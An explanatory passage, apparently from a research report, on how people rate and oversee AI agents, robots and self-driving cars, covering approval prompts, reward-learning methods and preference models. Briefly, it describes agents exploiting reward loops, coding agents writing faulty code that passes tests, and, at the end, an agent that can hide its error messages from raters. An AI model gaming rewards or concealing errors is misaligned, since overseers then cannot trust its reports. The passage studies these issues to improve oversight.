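A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had 12 employees of a technology company judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. The employees used an ordinary record of the agent's steps for half the questions. For the rest, they used a new display that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

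When people spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old, which isn't a meaningful difference in so small a study. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the old.

The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent assessed as met, even if that assessment was wrong. This may explain why Hossain and colleagues saw the opposite pattern, with confidence matching accuracy slightly better for their consequence statement than for the log. Their facts came from a record that didn't rely on the agent's own account. The studies differ in many other ways, but a tick that only repeats the agent's assessment is an obvious thing to remove.

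People may also fail to notice that they have stopped checking properly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers tasks in which a coding agent sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the basic tests. The programmers missed the fault in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the fault and 3.49 when they missed it. A developer who wants to know which approvals to review again should therefore ask people how carefully they checked, as well as how sure they are.

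A visible failure by the agent may make people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall the programmers caught about as many hidden faults before a visible failure as after one.

Watching an agent continuously also has drawbacks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Human supervision helped the agents avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed the supervisors' attention and added to their mental load.

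### What to show for two actions

The old backup discussed earlier has a 10% chance of holding something important, and deleting it outright scored −1.1. The agent could instead move it to a spare disk for 30 days. A user who needs the backup and notices within that time that it is gone can restore it, which scores −1. If everyone who needs it notices in time, moving it scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and the agent should go ahead without asking. If only half of them notice, the score is −0.15. Moving the backup breaks even when about 58% notice in time.

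For this action, the system should therefore make sure the user notices the move. It can skip the prompt and show a message afterwards: "Moved backup-2023 to the spare disk. 12 of its files exist nowhere else. You can restore it until 4 January." The system should prompt the user on 4 January, before it deletes the backup for good, and the prompt should name those 12 files.

Now suppose that the agent wants to email customers about a price change. Nobody can recall the message, so the user needs to see it first. In the student study *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), nearly everyone was dissatisfied when an agent sent an email without showing it to them, while some of the same students wanted no interruptions when it searched their files. A prompt for the customer email could look like this:

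| Part | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Original request | "Tell customers on the annual plan about the new price." |
| Action | Send this message to 412 addresses (the message and list open with a click) |
| Consequence | 57 of these customers are on the monthly plan. They will also receive the annual price. |
| Can it be undone? | No |
| Not known | Whether anyone on the list has cancelled since 1 November |
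| If you refuse | Customers will not hear today. The price changes in three weeks. |
| Choices | Send to all, remove the 57, save as a draft, refuse |

The system should take the list of addresses from the action it will actually carry out, and the count of 57 from the customer database, rather than taking either from the agent's own description. Anthropic similarly hides the agent's explanations from its automatic checker so that they can't influence it to approve. The line about refusing keeps the prompt from naming only the harms of sending. The approval should cover only this message and these addresses, so the agent has to ask again if it changes either.

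## Rating robots and self-driving cars

Unlike an AI that pauses at an approval prompt, a robot keeps moving while someone trains it with a reward button. The person could therefore press the button to rate the last movement or to influence the next one. Learning algorithms have usually treated the press as a rating of the last movement.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people use rewards both to judge what a robot has just done and to guide what it does next. Players taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake by dragging the mouse up to reward her and down to punish her. Suppose Sophie has just put down the flour, and a player who wants her to pick up the bowl next gives a reward just before she reaches for it. The algorithm learns that putting down the flour was a good move.

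The player in this example has made a foresight rating of an action that Sophie hasn't taken yet. The rating may be a good one, and the error comes from attaching it to the wrong action. If many players do this at the same point in the task, the error is systematic.

Thomaz and Breazeal then gave players a separate way to steer. Sophie waited a second and a half before each action, and if the player right-clicked an object in that time, Sophie chose at random among the actions involving it. Among 28 players, those who could steer needed 14.6 attempts on average to teach the task, while those who could only reward needed 28.5. The players who could steer also averaged fewer actions (368 versus 816) and fewer failed attempts (11.8 versus 18.9).

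These results don't show that the rewards became more accurate, because a click on the bowl also gives Sophie useful information. In another test, one expert trained 20 copies of Sophie and rewarded actions the same way whether or not steering was available. Steering still cut the number of actions by 39%. The pair's later work provides better evidence for separate channels, since adding a button for encouragement made people less likely to use the reward signal to encourage the robot.

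Two surveys have since made the same distinction. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) uses "guidance" for advice about future actions and "feedback" for advice about past ones. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) separates signals about how good an action was from signals about what to do. Similarly, a thumbs-up on a software agent's half-finished task could mean "that step was right" or "keep going". A separate box for "what should it do next?" would at least let people record the second message separately.

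### Two ways to read a reward

A reward that is clearly for the last action can still depend on what the trainer expects to happen next. A trainer who rewards a robot for picking up a full glass may be thinking only of the grasp, or may also expect the robot to carry the glass without spilling it. Two well-known learning methods make different assumptions about whether rewards reflect such expectations.

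TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assumes that a good trainer's reward for an action already accounts for its long-term effects. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time and must determine which earlier actions earned them. A TAMER robot instead fits a model, H(s, a), that predicts the reward a trainer would give for action a in situation s, and takes the action with the highest prediction without considering later rewards.

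This makes learning fast, but the robot's foresight is only as good as the trainer's. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that such methods leave the user responsible for avoiding long-term harm. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) add that the trainer has to micromanage the robot.

Adding up the rewards causes a different problem. People tend to give more reward than punishment, and Knox and Stone found in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that this can lead to "positive circuits". Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards a door and −0.5 for each step away. A robot that steps back and forth gains 0.5 each cycle and can repeat this forever. Going through the door ends the task and the rewards, so a robot that gives enough weight to future reward will never go through it.

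COACH, from MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, treats a reward as a comparison with what the robot currently does. In symbols, the feedback is roughly the *advantage*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is how well things will go if the robot takes action a now and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is how well they will go if it behaves as usual from the start. A positive reward therefore means that action a is better than what the robot normally does.

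To see whether people give feedback like this, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. In each of the first two rounds, one group saw a "bad" dog walk through the green squares, another saw an "alright" dog take a detour, and a third saw a "good" dog take the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50.

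The table shows the average rating for the first step of that detour. The advantage column assumes, for illustration, that the route through the green is worth 2, the detour 6 and the best route 10.

| Earlier behaviour | Advantage of the detour | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 6 − 2 = +4 | +9.8 |
| Alright | 6 − 6 = 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | 6 − 10 = −4 | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise, although the step was identical. But the formula doesn't fit the middle row. A dog that repeats itself should get a rating near zero, but it got the lowest average of the three (though not reliably lower than the "good" dog's). Perhaps people were annoyed that the dog had ignored two rounds of their feedback, which had no effect because the researchers had programmed its behaviour in advance.

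The same thing could happen to anyone who collects scores over several versions of a system. If raters compare each version with the last one they saw, an action that earned 8 in March may earn 5 in June because the system's other actions have improved. A developer can check for this by mixing a few March clips into the June batch.

The two methods also require different forecasts from the trainer. MacGlashan and colleagues note that TAMER's reading of feedback fits a trainer who judges an action as if the robot will act as well as possible afterwards. COACH's reading fits a trainer who judges it as if the robot will carry on as it does now. If the robot usually spills what it carries, picking up the full glass is good on the first assumption and bad on the second. Rating instructions seldom specify which assumption to use, but one sentence would be enough: "Assume the robot continues as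 it has in the clips you have seen."

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried both methods, COACH and TAMER, on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, and in that time the robot makes 6 to 24 more decisions. Both methods allow for the delay. COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three and failed on the two that combined simpler behaviours.

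A reward could also make TAMER unlearn a correct behavior. The trainer used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it one reward for staying, and it moved forward. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so it lowered its estimate for staying until moving had the higher estimate. Under COACH, by contrast, any reward for an action makes that action more likely.

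The trainer was one of the paper's authors and used strategies that COACH was designed for, so this is weak evidence that COACH would do better with ordinary users. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) compared TAMER with a variant of COACH in a simple grid world. TAMER did poorly when the feedback was an ordinary reward and had some difficulty when it was an advantage, while the COACH variant handled both. The paper notes that TAMER did well with advantage feedback in other experiments.

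### After the reward button

TAMER and COACH are now mostly of historical interest, although the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) still describes both, along with corrections and comparisons between two attempts. Researchers have also tried training the people who give the rewards. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) describes an interface where people practise giving rewards, see the ideal reward beside their own, and move on to harder tasks as they improve. This could teach people how to use the reward scale, but someone must first know the ideal reward for the practice task.

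Designers can also choose whether the robot or the person decides when a rating is due. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares feedback that the robot asks for with feedback that people volunteer. Volunteers presumably respond at moments that strike them as especially good or alarming, which makes their silence hard to interpret. Akalin and Loutfi report that people give less feedback as training goes on and attribute this to boredom or fatigue. But COACH's formula predicts the same decline in an attentive trainer, because the advantage of an action shrinks to zero as the robot adopts it.

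*Value models* have since taken over much of the scoring. They use observations of a robot to estimate how well it is doing the task. *RoboValue* (2026) benchmarks these models on 15 simulated and 20 real manipulation tasks. It lists their uses as choosing training data, supplying rewards and ranking possible actions.

### How Waymo's raters score a path

It is unsafe to train a self-driving car by letting it crash and then giving it negative feedback, so developers often have people rate paths the car hasn't driven. The ratings in WOD-E2E, a dataset from the self-driving company Waymo, are a well-documented example. Xu and colleagues produced them in four steps.

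Researchers first searched driving logs for rare events, such as a cyclist losing control or furniture in the road. People then threw out about 70% of the results. The remaining scenes made up about 0.03% of the driving.

Next, a labeller watched the whole 20-second scene, worked out what the car should have done, and went back to mark the *critical moment*, the earliest frame in which the event was visible. The instructions also specified a frame in which the car had already begun to respond.

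A prediction model then generated up to 64 paths from that moment. Software grouped them by manoeuvre and usually kept fewer than 12. Raters picked three of these, including at least one they considered appropriate, and scored each out of 10 using the deductions described earlier. The best of the three always scored at least 6, the minimum for a path that counts as safe and feasible.

The raters can see what other road users did, but have to imagine how those road users would have reacted to a path the car didn't take. The score therefore combines a prediction of those reactions with hindsight about everything else, and the car didn't have that hindsight when it chose its path.

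Rating paths only by what the recording shows can favour the wrong one even if the raters have no hindsight bias. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, and in 1 of every 20 such scenes the pedestrian steps out. A path that keeps its speed gets 10 points in the other 19 scenes. Even if it gets 0 in the scene where it hits the pedestrian, it averages 9.5. A path that slows down loses 1 point for needless braking in those 19 scenes and gets 10 when the pedestrian steps out, so it averages 9.05 and ranks below the path that hits the pedestrian.

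A careful rater would deduct for the risk in all 20 scenes. Waymo's criteria allow this, since they cover unsafe conditions as well as collisions. The selection of scenes also biases ratings in the opposite direction. A search for dangerous events will mostly find the scene in which the pedestrian stepped out and omit the 19 in which nothing happened, so slowing down will look right nearly every time. A car trained only on these scores might brake for every pedestrian at a kerb. A developer could begin to test which effect is larger by having some raters score the same paths with the recording cut off at the critical moment.

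### Scoring paths that nobody rated

A driving model will rarely propose exactly one of the three rated paths, so Xu and colleagues score a new path by how close it comes to them. They compare positions three and five seconds ahead. At speeds above 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h), a path within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways of a rated path at three seconds gets that path's full score. At five seconds the allowances are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. At walking pace they are half as large. Beyond the allowance,

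score = rater's score × 0.1^(r − 1),

where r is the larger of the sideways and lengthways distances, each divided by its allowance. The new path takes the best score that any of the three rated paths gives it. The results for three and five seconds are averaged, and anything below 4 becomes 4.

Suppose raters gave one path a 10, and a fast-moving car's path is 1.5 metres to the side of it at three seconds and 1.8 metres at five, with no other rated path nearby. The car's path scores 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2 at three seconds and 10 at five, an average of 6.6.

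The formula assumes that paths close together are about equally good. They usually are, but a path that passes a cyclist and one that hits the cyclist may be only a metre apart, and both could get 10. The minimum score of 4 is also a problem because it gives the same score to a path that copies one the raters scored 1 and to a sensible path far from all three rated paths. In one of the paper's examples, a model got the minimum for driving between two rated manoeuvres, in a region nobody had rated. This matters little for ranking models on a leaderboard, but Poutine, the model mentioned earlier, was trained with this score as its reward, which discourages a dangerous path no more than an unfamiliar one.

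Xu and colleagues checked the metric by changing a model in ways that should improve it. Training on rare scenes, adding cameras and sampling several answers raised its score from 7.14 to 7.39. This is reassuring but doesn't show that higher-scoring models crash less. The test is *open-loop*, meaning that the model proposes a path but the car never follows it or faces the results. The researchers call this a limitation and say that realistic simulation would have required too much computing. They also don't report how often two raters agreed, so readers can't tell how much of a one-point difference is noise.

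### Braking and swerving

Raters may also prefer some manoeuvres for reasons other than expected harm. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments with 1,638 people in total. In the first, a self-driving car had to make an emergency stop in its lane or swerve, and either choice might lead to a collision with another road user. Some people learned how likely each collision was, while others learned that the likelihood was unknown.

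When people knew the probabilities, their judgments depended considerably on them. But they tended to treat staying in the lane and braking as the reasonable default, even when it didn't minimise the expected loss. For example, some people will choose to brake even if braking has a 50% chance of hitting someone and swerving has a 30% chance of hitting someone else just as hard.

That preference for braking is a systematic error by the standard of the ideal score, but it may not be a mistake in any other sense. People might think it is worse to steer towards someone who was in no danger, or value cars that behave predictably. A developer can find out whether raters hold such values or misjudge the probabilities by asking for the probabilities and the verdict separately. If raters get the probabilities right and still choose braking, more information won't change their answer, and whether the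 car should follow it is a question of policy.

In the second experiment, people judged the car's choice after it had hit someone. The outcome and hindsight affected their opinion of braking less than their opinion of swerving. So a company that rates manoeuvres after crashes will probably penalise swerving more than braking for the same bad luck. A car trained on those ratings will learn to brake in its lane even in some cases where swerving would have been safer. Collecting the ratings before the outcome is known would remove this extra penalty but not people's initial preference for braking.

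### Takeovers as ratings

Another kind of rating occurs when the driver of a self-driving car on the road takes control, in effect judging the car's plan unacceptable. Developers get many of these ratings for free, but each is a forecast, and by acting on it the driver usually makes it impossible to check. If the driver brakes and no crash follows, either the braking prevented one or the car would not have crashed anyway.

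Needless takeovers could easily outnumber necessary ones. Suppose 1 moment in 100 is dangerous, and drivers take over in 90% of dangerous moments and 2% of harmless ones. In 10,000 moments, they would make 90 necessary takeovers and 198 needless ones, so only 31% of takeovers would be evidence of a bad plan.

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model on 11,162 driver takeovers in three Chinese cities. They acknowledge that drivers sometimes intervene too late or unnecessarily, which makes it risky to copy what the driver did.

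1. Generate alternatives for each moment. Some are variations on the car's own plans. Others are the driver's correction, moved earlier by between half a second and 2.5 seconds.
2. Train a scorer to rank the alternatives. It learns from normal driving which paths resemble good driving. For any moment in the six seconds before a takeover, it treats the path the car actually followed as a negative example and learns to rank that path below the alternatives.
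3. Retrain the driving model. In those six seconds, the best-scoring alternative replaces the recorded path as the model's target, but only if it beats the recorded path by a set margin. This happened about 34% of the time.

The researchers tested the new model in 587 reconstructed traffic scenes. A run succeeded if it passed automatic checks, including checks for collisions. The original model succeeded in 70.9% of scenes, a model that copied the drivers in 75.3%, and the new model in 81.6%. Much of the gain seems to depend on the negative examples. In a comparison on 591 scenes, success fell from 81.4% to 77.2% without them.

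The six-second rule is crude, though. A recorded path that starts half a second before a takeover consists mostly of the human's driving, and the scorer learns to mark that down too, which makes sense if the driver reacted late but not if the driver reacted well. Navigation problems, such as failing to take a right turn, accounted for 36% of the takeovers, so a "negative" label often means that the car was going the wrong way rather than about to crash. Ren and colleagues don't count how many takeovers were late or needless, so the labels' error rate is unknown.

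Takeovers also miss dangers that the driver doesn't notice. If a car passes too close to a cyclist while the driver is looking elsewhere, the driver doesn't take over, and the training treats the moment as normal driving. Because takeovers record only the dangers that drivers can foresee, a car trained on them could miss the same dangers its drivers missed. Reviewing a random sample of driving without takeovers would help find these dangers.

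### Running the alternatives

Developers can reduce the need to imagine consequences by simulating each candidate path. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DriveSTA, a method that bends and stretches the path a human driver took, simulates a car following each version, and scores the result against the recorded traffic. After filtering, the method produced 2.61 million usable paths for about 96,000 real scenes, far more than people could rate.

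Fixed rules do the scoring. The overall score is

collision score × road score × weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort,

where the road score measures whether the car stays on drivable ground. Because the first two terms multiply everything else, a path that scores zero for collisions scores zero overall, however smooth it is. Waymo's raters, by contrast, normally take off only 2 points for a safety fault.

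The resulting planner scored 95.1 out of 100 on a standard test, compared with 94.8 for the earlier planner it builds on. The test uses the same kind of rules as the training, so this small gain mainly shows that the planner learned the rules. The original problem also remains, because the recorded traffic in the simulations doesn't respond to the car, as in Ren and colleagues' test scenes. A car that stops for a pedestrian may be hit from behind by a recorded car whose driver would have braked in reality, and a car that cuts in front of someone may avoid a collision because the recorded driver happened to slow down.

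The obvious remedy is to simulate traffic that reacts, and Rao and colleagues also tested their planner in a setting where other road users respond. Developers can also generate new events for training. Ren and colleagues describe World Engine, which creates dangerous traffic situations from fleet logs, and report improvements in tests on real roads. Those road tests are better evidence than a higher score in the same simulator because they include the reactions of real drivers.

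In all these systems, software scores the simulated drive. If a human rater watched it and scored it instead, the rating would use simulated hindsight. For the swerve around the cyclist, the rater should see several plausible reactions by the cyclist, with an estimate of how common each is. A single clip in which the cyclist brakes in time would only replace the rater's guess with the simulator's prediction, and the rater may find a vivid clip harder to doubt.

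For robots, the "simulator" may be a world model that generates video of what the robot's camera would see next. A person could watch the robot pick up the glass and carry it across the room before the real one moves. An AI judge could do the same, and *RoboValue* notes that some planners already use value models to score predicted future states. The score can then be wrong because either the prediction or the judge is wrong. These errors may also reinforce each other. If both models were trained mostly on successful attempts, the video may show the robot carrying the glass safely when the real one would drop it, and the judge will have been trained on few examples of a grip about to slip. Developers should therefore compare generated videos with real runs that failed, since a world model that misses failures can still look accurate on average if most real runs succeed.

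## Working out what a score contains

A rater who prefers one clip of a robot to another might like what happened in the clip, expect the robot to do well afterwards, or think it made the best of a bad start. The recorded choice is the same in each case, so a developer who fits a reward model to thousands of such choices has to assume what the raters were judging. If the assumption is wrong, the developer can build a rater's forecast into the reward model as if it were the rater's goal.

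### Three assumptions

Each clip is a *segment*, a short piece of a *trajectory*, which is the full sequence of situations the robot was in and actions it took. Suppose each step has a reward, r, for how good that step was in itself, and each situation has a value, V, for the total reward still to come. Researchers have proposed several ways of combining these into a score for the segment, including

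partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T;

regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)];

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end).

V\* is the value of a situation if the robot acts as well as possible from then on. V is the value the rater expects, which may be wrong.

Christiano and colleagues used partial return, so their formula assumes that raters ignore everything outside the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same start. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argued for bootstrapped return. All three measures go into the same formula for the probability of a choice, but regret enters with a minus sign because lower regret is better.

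Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two cars near a brick wall. Car A speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before it gets there. Car B starts where some damage is unavoidable and ends up with only a scrape. With made-up numbers, the scores look like this.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Start value | 0 | −1 |
| End value | −50 | 0 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
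| Regret | 50 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | −50 | −1 |

If raters count partial return, they will prefer car A, because the crash hasn't happened yet. If they count regret or bootstrapped return, they will prefer car B, as most people presumably would.

Suppose a rater wrongly thinks car A can still brake in time, and puts its end value at −0.5. Car A's bootstrapped return is then −0.5, which is higher than car B's −1, so a rater who counts bootstrapped return will switch to car A. A rater who counts regret will still prefer car B, because even with the mistaken end value, car A's regret is 0.5 and car B's is 0.

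The predictions differ because bootstrapped return measures how well off each car will be overall, while regret measures how well each was driven and so doesn't penalize car B for its bad start. If both clips start from the same situation, the start values cancel, and the two scores rank the clips the same way as long as they use the same values.

The regret formula above is for actions with predictable results. When chance plays a part, Knox and colleagues add up V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the actions in the segment, where Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. This sum leaves out luck, so buying a winning lottery ticket has the same regret as buying a losing one, but a higher partial return. A rater who fits this version of the model has no outcome bias, and the experiments on heart operations and roulette bets suggest that such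 raters are rare.

### What people seem to count

To see which score fits real choices better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van gained 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost 1 or 2 on each move, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

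Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. Its average error was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model gave the choice people made a typical probability of roughly 57%, and partial return gave it roughly 54%, so neither is much use for predicting a single answer.

When pairs of clips had the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more between start and end, with a correlation of at least 0.3. This is better evidence that people consider more than the reward within the clip.

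The choice of model mattered most when data was scarce. With 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model, while with about 180 or more, both did so every time. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the partial-return model. Without them, it produced worse driving than moving at random.

The workers knew the exact rewards, which real raters don't. Because every move in the game had a predictable result, the experiment also can't show whether people were judging the van's decisions or the position it ended up in.

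Even if raters did count only partial return, their choices could leave out information the robot needs. A van will hurry to its destination if it loses 1 at every step, but will avoid arriving if it gains 1 at every step, so that it can keep collecting reward. The two rewards differ by 2 per step, but this difference cancels out when two segments are equally long, so the developer can't tell from the comparisons which reward is right. This is the same problem as with the robot that stepped back and forth in front of a door.

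Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret don't have this problem, because enough of them will always identify the best behaviour. The proof assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour, but developers often want AI for tasks where people can't.

### When a forecast passes for a reward

Suppose people choose by regret, but the developer fits the partial-return formula. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the number the program produces for each action then approximates the *optimal advantage*, which is COACH's advantage measured against the best possible behaviour instead of the robot's usual behaviour. The optimal advantage equals regret with the sign reversed, so it is 0 for the best action in any situation and negative for every worse action.

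If the numbers are exact, the mistake does no harm. A robot that tries to collect as much advantage as possible can't get more than 0 in total, and it gets 0 by taking the best action every time. It doesn't have to plan ahead, because the numbers already reflect the raters' foresight. This may be why the partial-return formula works well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

But fitted numbers contain errors. Suppose waiting beside a door has a true advantage of −1, and every fitted number is 1.2 too high. Waiting now earns 0.2 per step, so a robot that adds up its rewards will wait forever. Comparisons of equally long segments won't expose this error because it cancels out. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues attribute this danger to loops like this, where the robot returns to the situation it started from. They advise treating the numbers as advantages and having the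 robot take the action with the highest one, much as a TAMER robot does, because adding 1.2 to every number doesn't change which action has the highest.

The same question arises with chatbots. Raters often compare single replies, and developers then train the chatbot as if each conversation ended with the reply. Knox and colleagues point out that this makes sense if the score is an advantage, because the rater has already considered where the reply will lead. If the rater judged only the reply itself, the training ignores its effect on the rest of the conversation.

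### Changing what raters count

A developer can try to get raters to judge the way a formula assumes, rather than look for a formula that fits how they already judge. Christiano and colleagues tried this by instructing raters to judge only what happened in the clip. It seems to have worked only in part, since Marklund and Van Roy note that the reward functions learned in that study included rewards people anticipated.

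Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the delivery game to test several ways of influencing how people choose. In each experiment, one group got help choosing by partial return, another got help choosing by regret, and a control group got neither. "Yes" in the table means a group's choices fitted the intended score significantly better than the control group's did.

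| What the researchers changed | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score beside each segment | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them, then switched to a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes | Slightly, not significant |

The display is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate the score wouldn't need raters. Teaching is more practical, but the lesson on regret didn't carry over to the new game. People who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return. They may also have had less room to improve, since the control group's choices already fairly closely matched what regret would predict.

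Rewording the question is the easiest method. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place and asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question was meant to make them count where the van ended up, luck included, but their choices moved significantly towards regret, which leaves luck out.

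The statistical tests in the smaller experiments compared individual choices, but only nine or ten people per group made those choices, so the results are probably less certain than they look. A developer who rewords a question should test the new wording on pairs like the two cars, where the scores disagree, before collecting thousands of answers.

Choices that fit the formula better don't guarantee a better reward function, either. People who had learned to calculate partial return followed it closely, but the reward function that the partial-return model learned from their choices led to comparatively poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this happened because choices based on partial return don't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. Raters who followed their own judgment might have given the model more information.

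### Longer clips

Rating by regret is hard because raters have to know what the best possible robot would do. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes an easier method, in which the rater adds the reward in the segment to a rough estimate of what will follow if the robot carries on as it does now. COACH makes the same assumption about the future. SP3O trains the robot directly on such comparisons without fitting a reward model.

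Assmus and colleagues also work out how long the segments should be. When a developer uses segments to estimate how well a robot performs, the error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

[1 / (1 − γ)] × √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν.

L is the number of steps in a segment, and N is the total number of steps raters watch. The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. ν is the largest mistake a rater makes about what comes after the segment.

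The second term comes from bad forecasts. Longer segments reduce it because raters see more of the future and have to imagine less. With γ at 0.99, 96% of the forecasting mistake remains in the bound when segments last 5 steps, and 61% when they last 50. But for the same viewing time, segments ten times as long mean a tenth as many comparisons, which makes the first term about three times as large. The best length balances the two terms and increases with the total number of steps watched, as it did in a simulated running task.

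SP3O beat three other methods on the longest versions of three simulated robot tasks, with at least one choice of segment length. The rater was also simulated, and its "forecast" was the reward the robot actually went on to earn. Each comparison used 50 simulated answers. The results show that adding a good forecast to a short clip works, but not what happens when the forecast is as bad as the one about car A's brakes.

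### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy consider raters with false beliefs. In their main example, a rater wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and wrongly believes that the map wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right beside the treasure. The rater therefore prefers clips in which the robot heads left. If the developer interprets these choices as advantages and assumes that the rater knows the map, the developer can only conclude that the rater likes the left edge for its own sake.

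With bootstrapped return, the program fits two functions, one for the rewards (r) and one for the rater's forecasts (V). It can separate them because a reward counts whenever the robot earns it, while a forecast counts only at the end of the clip. A rater who likes the left edge for its own sake will favour clips that pass through it, wherever they end, while one who thinks it leads to the treasure will favour clips that end at the edge. The developer can then discard the forecasts and let the robot pursue the rewards with an accurate map.

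Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people with the same goal on a grid of 25 squares. One of them believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for such a small grid.

The researchers deliberately made the task harder by leaving out pairs of clips that ended in the same square. When both clips end in the same situation, people's forecasts of what happens next cancel out, and the method learned faster from such pairs. A developer who controls which clips appear together can therefore remove much of the forecasting error without modelling it. But these pairs show only what people think of the route, so some clips must also run long enough to include the consequences.

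That is a problem for the method in general. In the wall example, neither clip shows a crash, so the raters' dislike of crashes can affect their choices only through the end value, where it is mixed with their beliefs about the brakes. The same problem arises if every clip lasts a minute and an agent deletes a file that the user won't miss until a month later.

The method also depends on how people choose. If they count partial return, it still works, because the program can set every forecast to zero. But they may instead score each move by where they believe it leads, even when the clip shows it leading somewhere else. Marklund and Van Roy show that if those beliefs are false, none of the three models reliably recovers the goal.

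Another approach is to measure the false belief separately. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) did this with people controlling a machine. A person may steer badly because their actions suit the physics they imagine rather than the real physics. For instance, people tend to underestimate inertia. In the paper's method, a person first does tasks with known goals, and the method searches for imagined physics that would make their actions sensible. It then uses those physics to infer what the person wants in tasks where the goal is unknown.

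Twelve people played *Lunar Lander*, a game where players land a spacecraft between two flags. The physics inferred from their play explained their actions better than the game's real physics did. Software could then estimate where a player was trying to go and steer the craft there, which helped people play.

With only one practice task, a person's actions can always be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, or rule out imagined results that could never occur in the real game. They also found that learning the goals and the beliefs together was usually too difficult.

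A developer could use this method with raters by asking them to stop a simulated car at a line before they compare clips of cars. Someone who keeps braking too late probably also overestimates how well the brakes work in the clips. This would be a new use of the method, and it would work only if people hold the same beliefs about braking when they watch as when they drive.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

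Raters can also be wrong about what has already happened, especially with software agents, where they read a log and don't see the whole system. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that has to install software and can hide its error messages.

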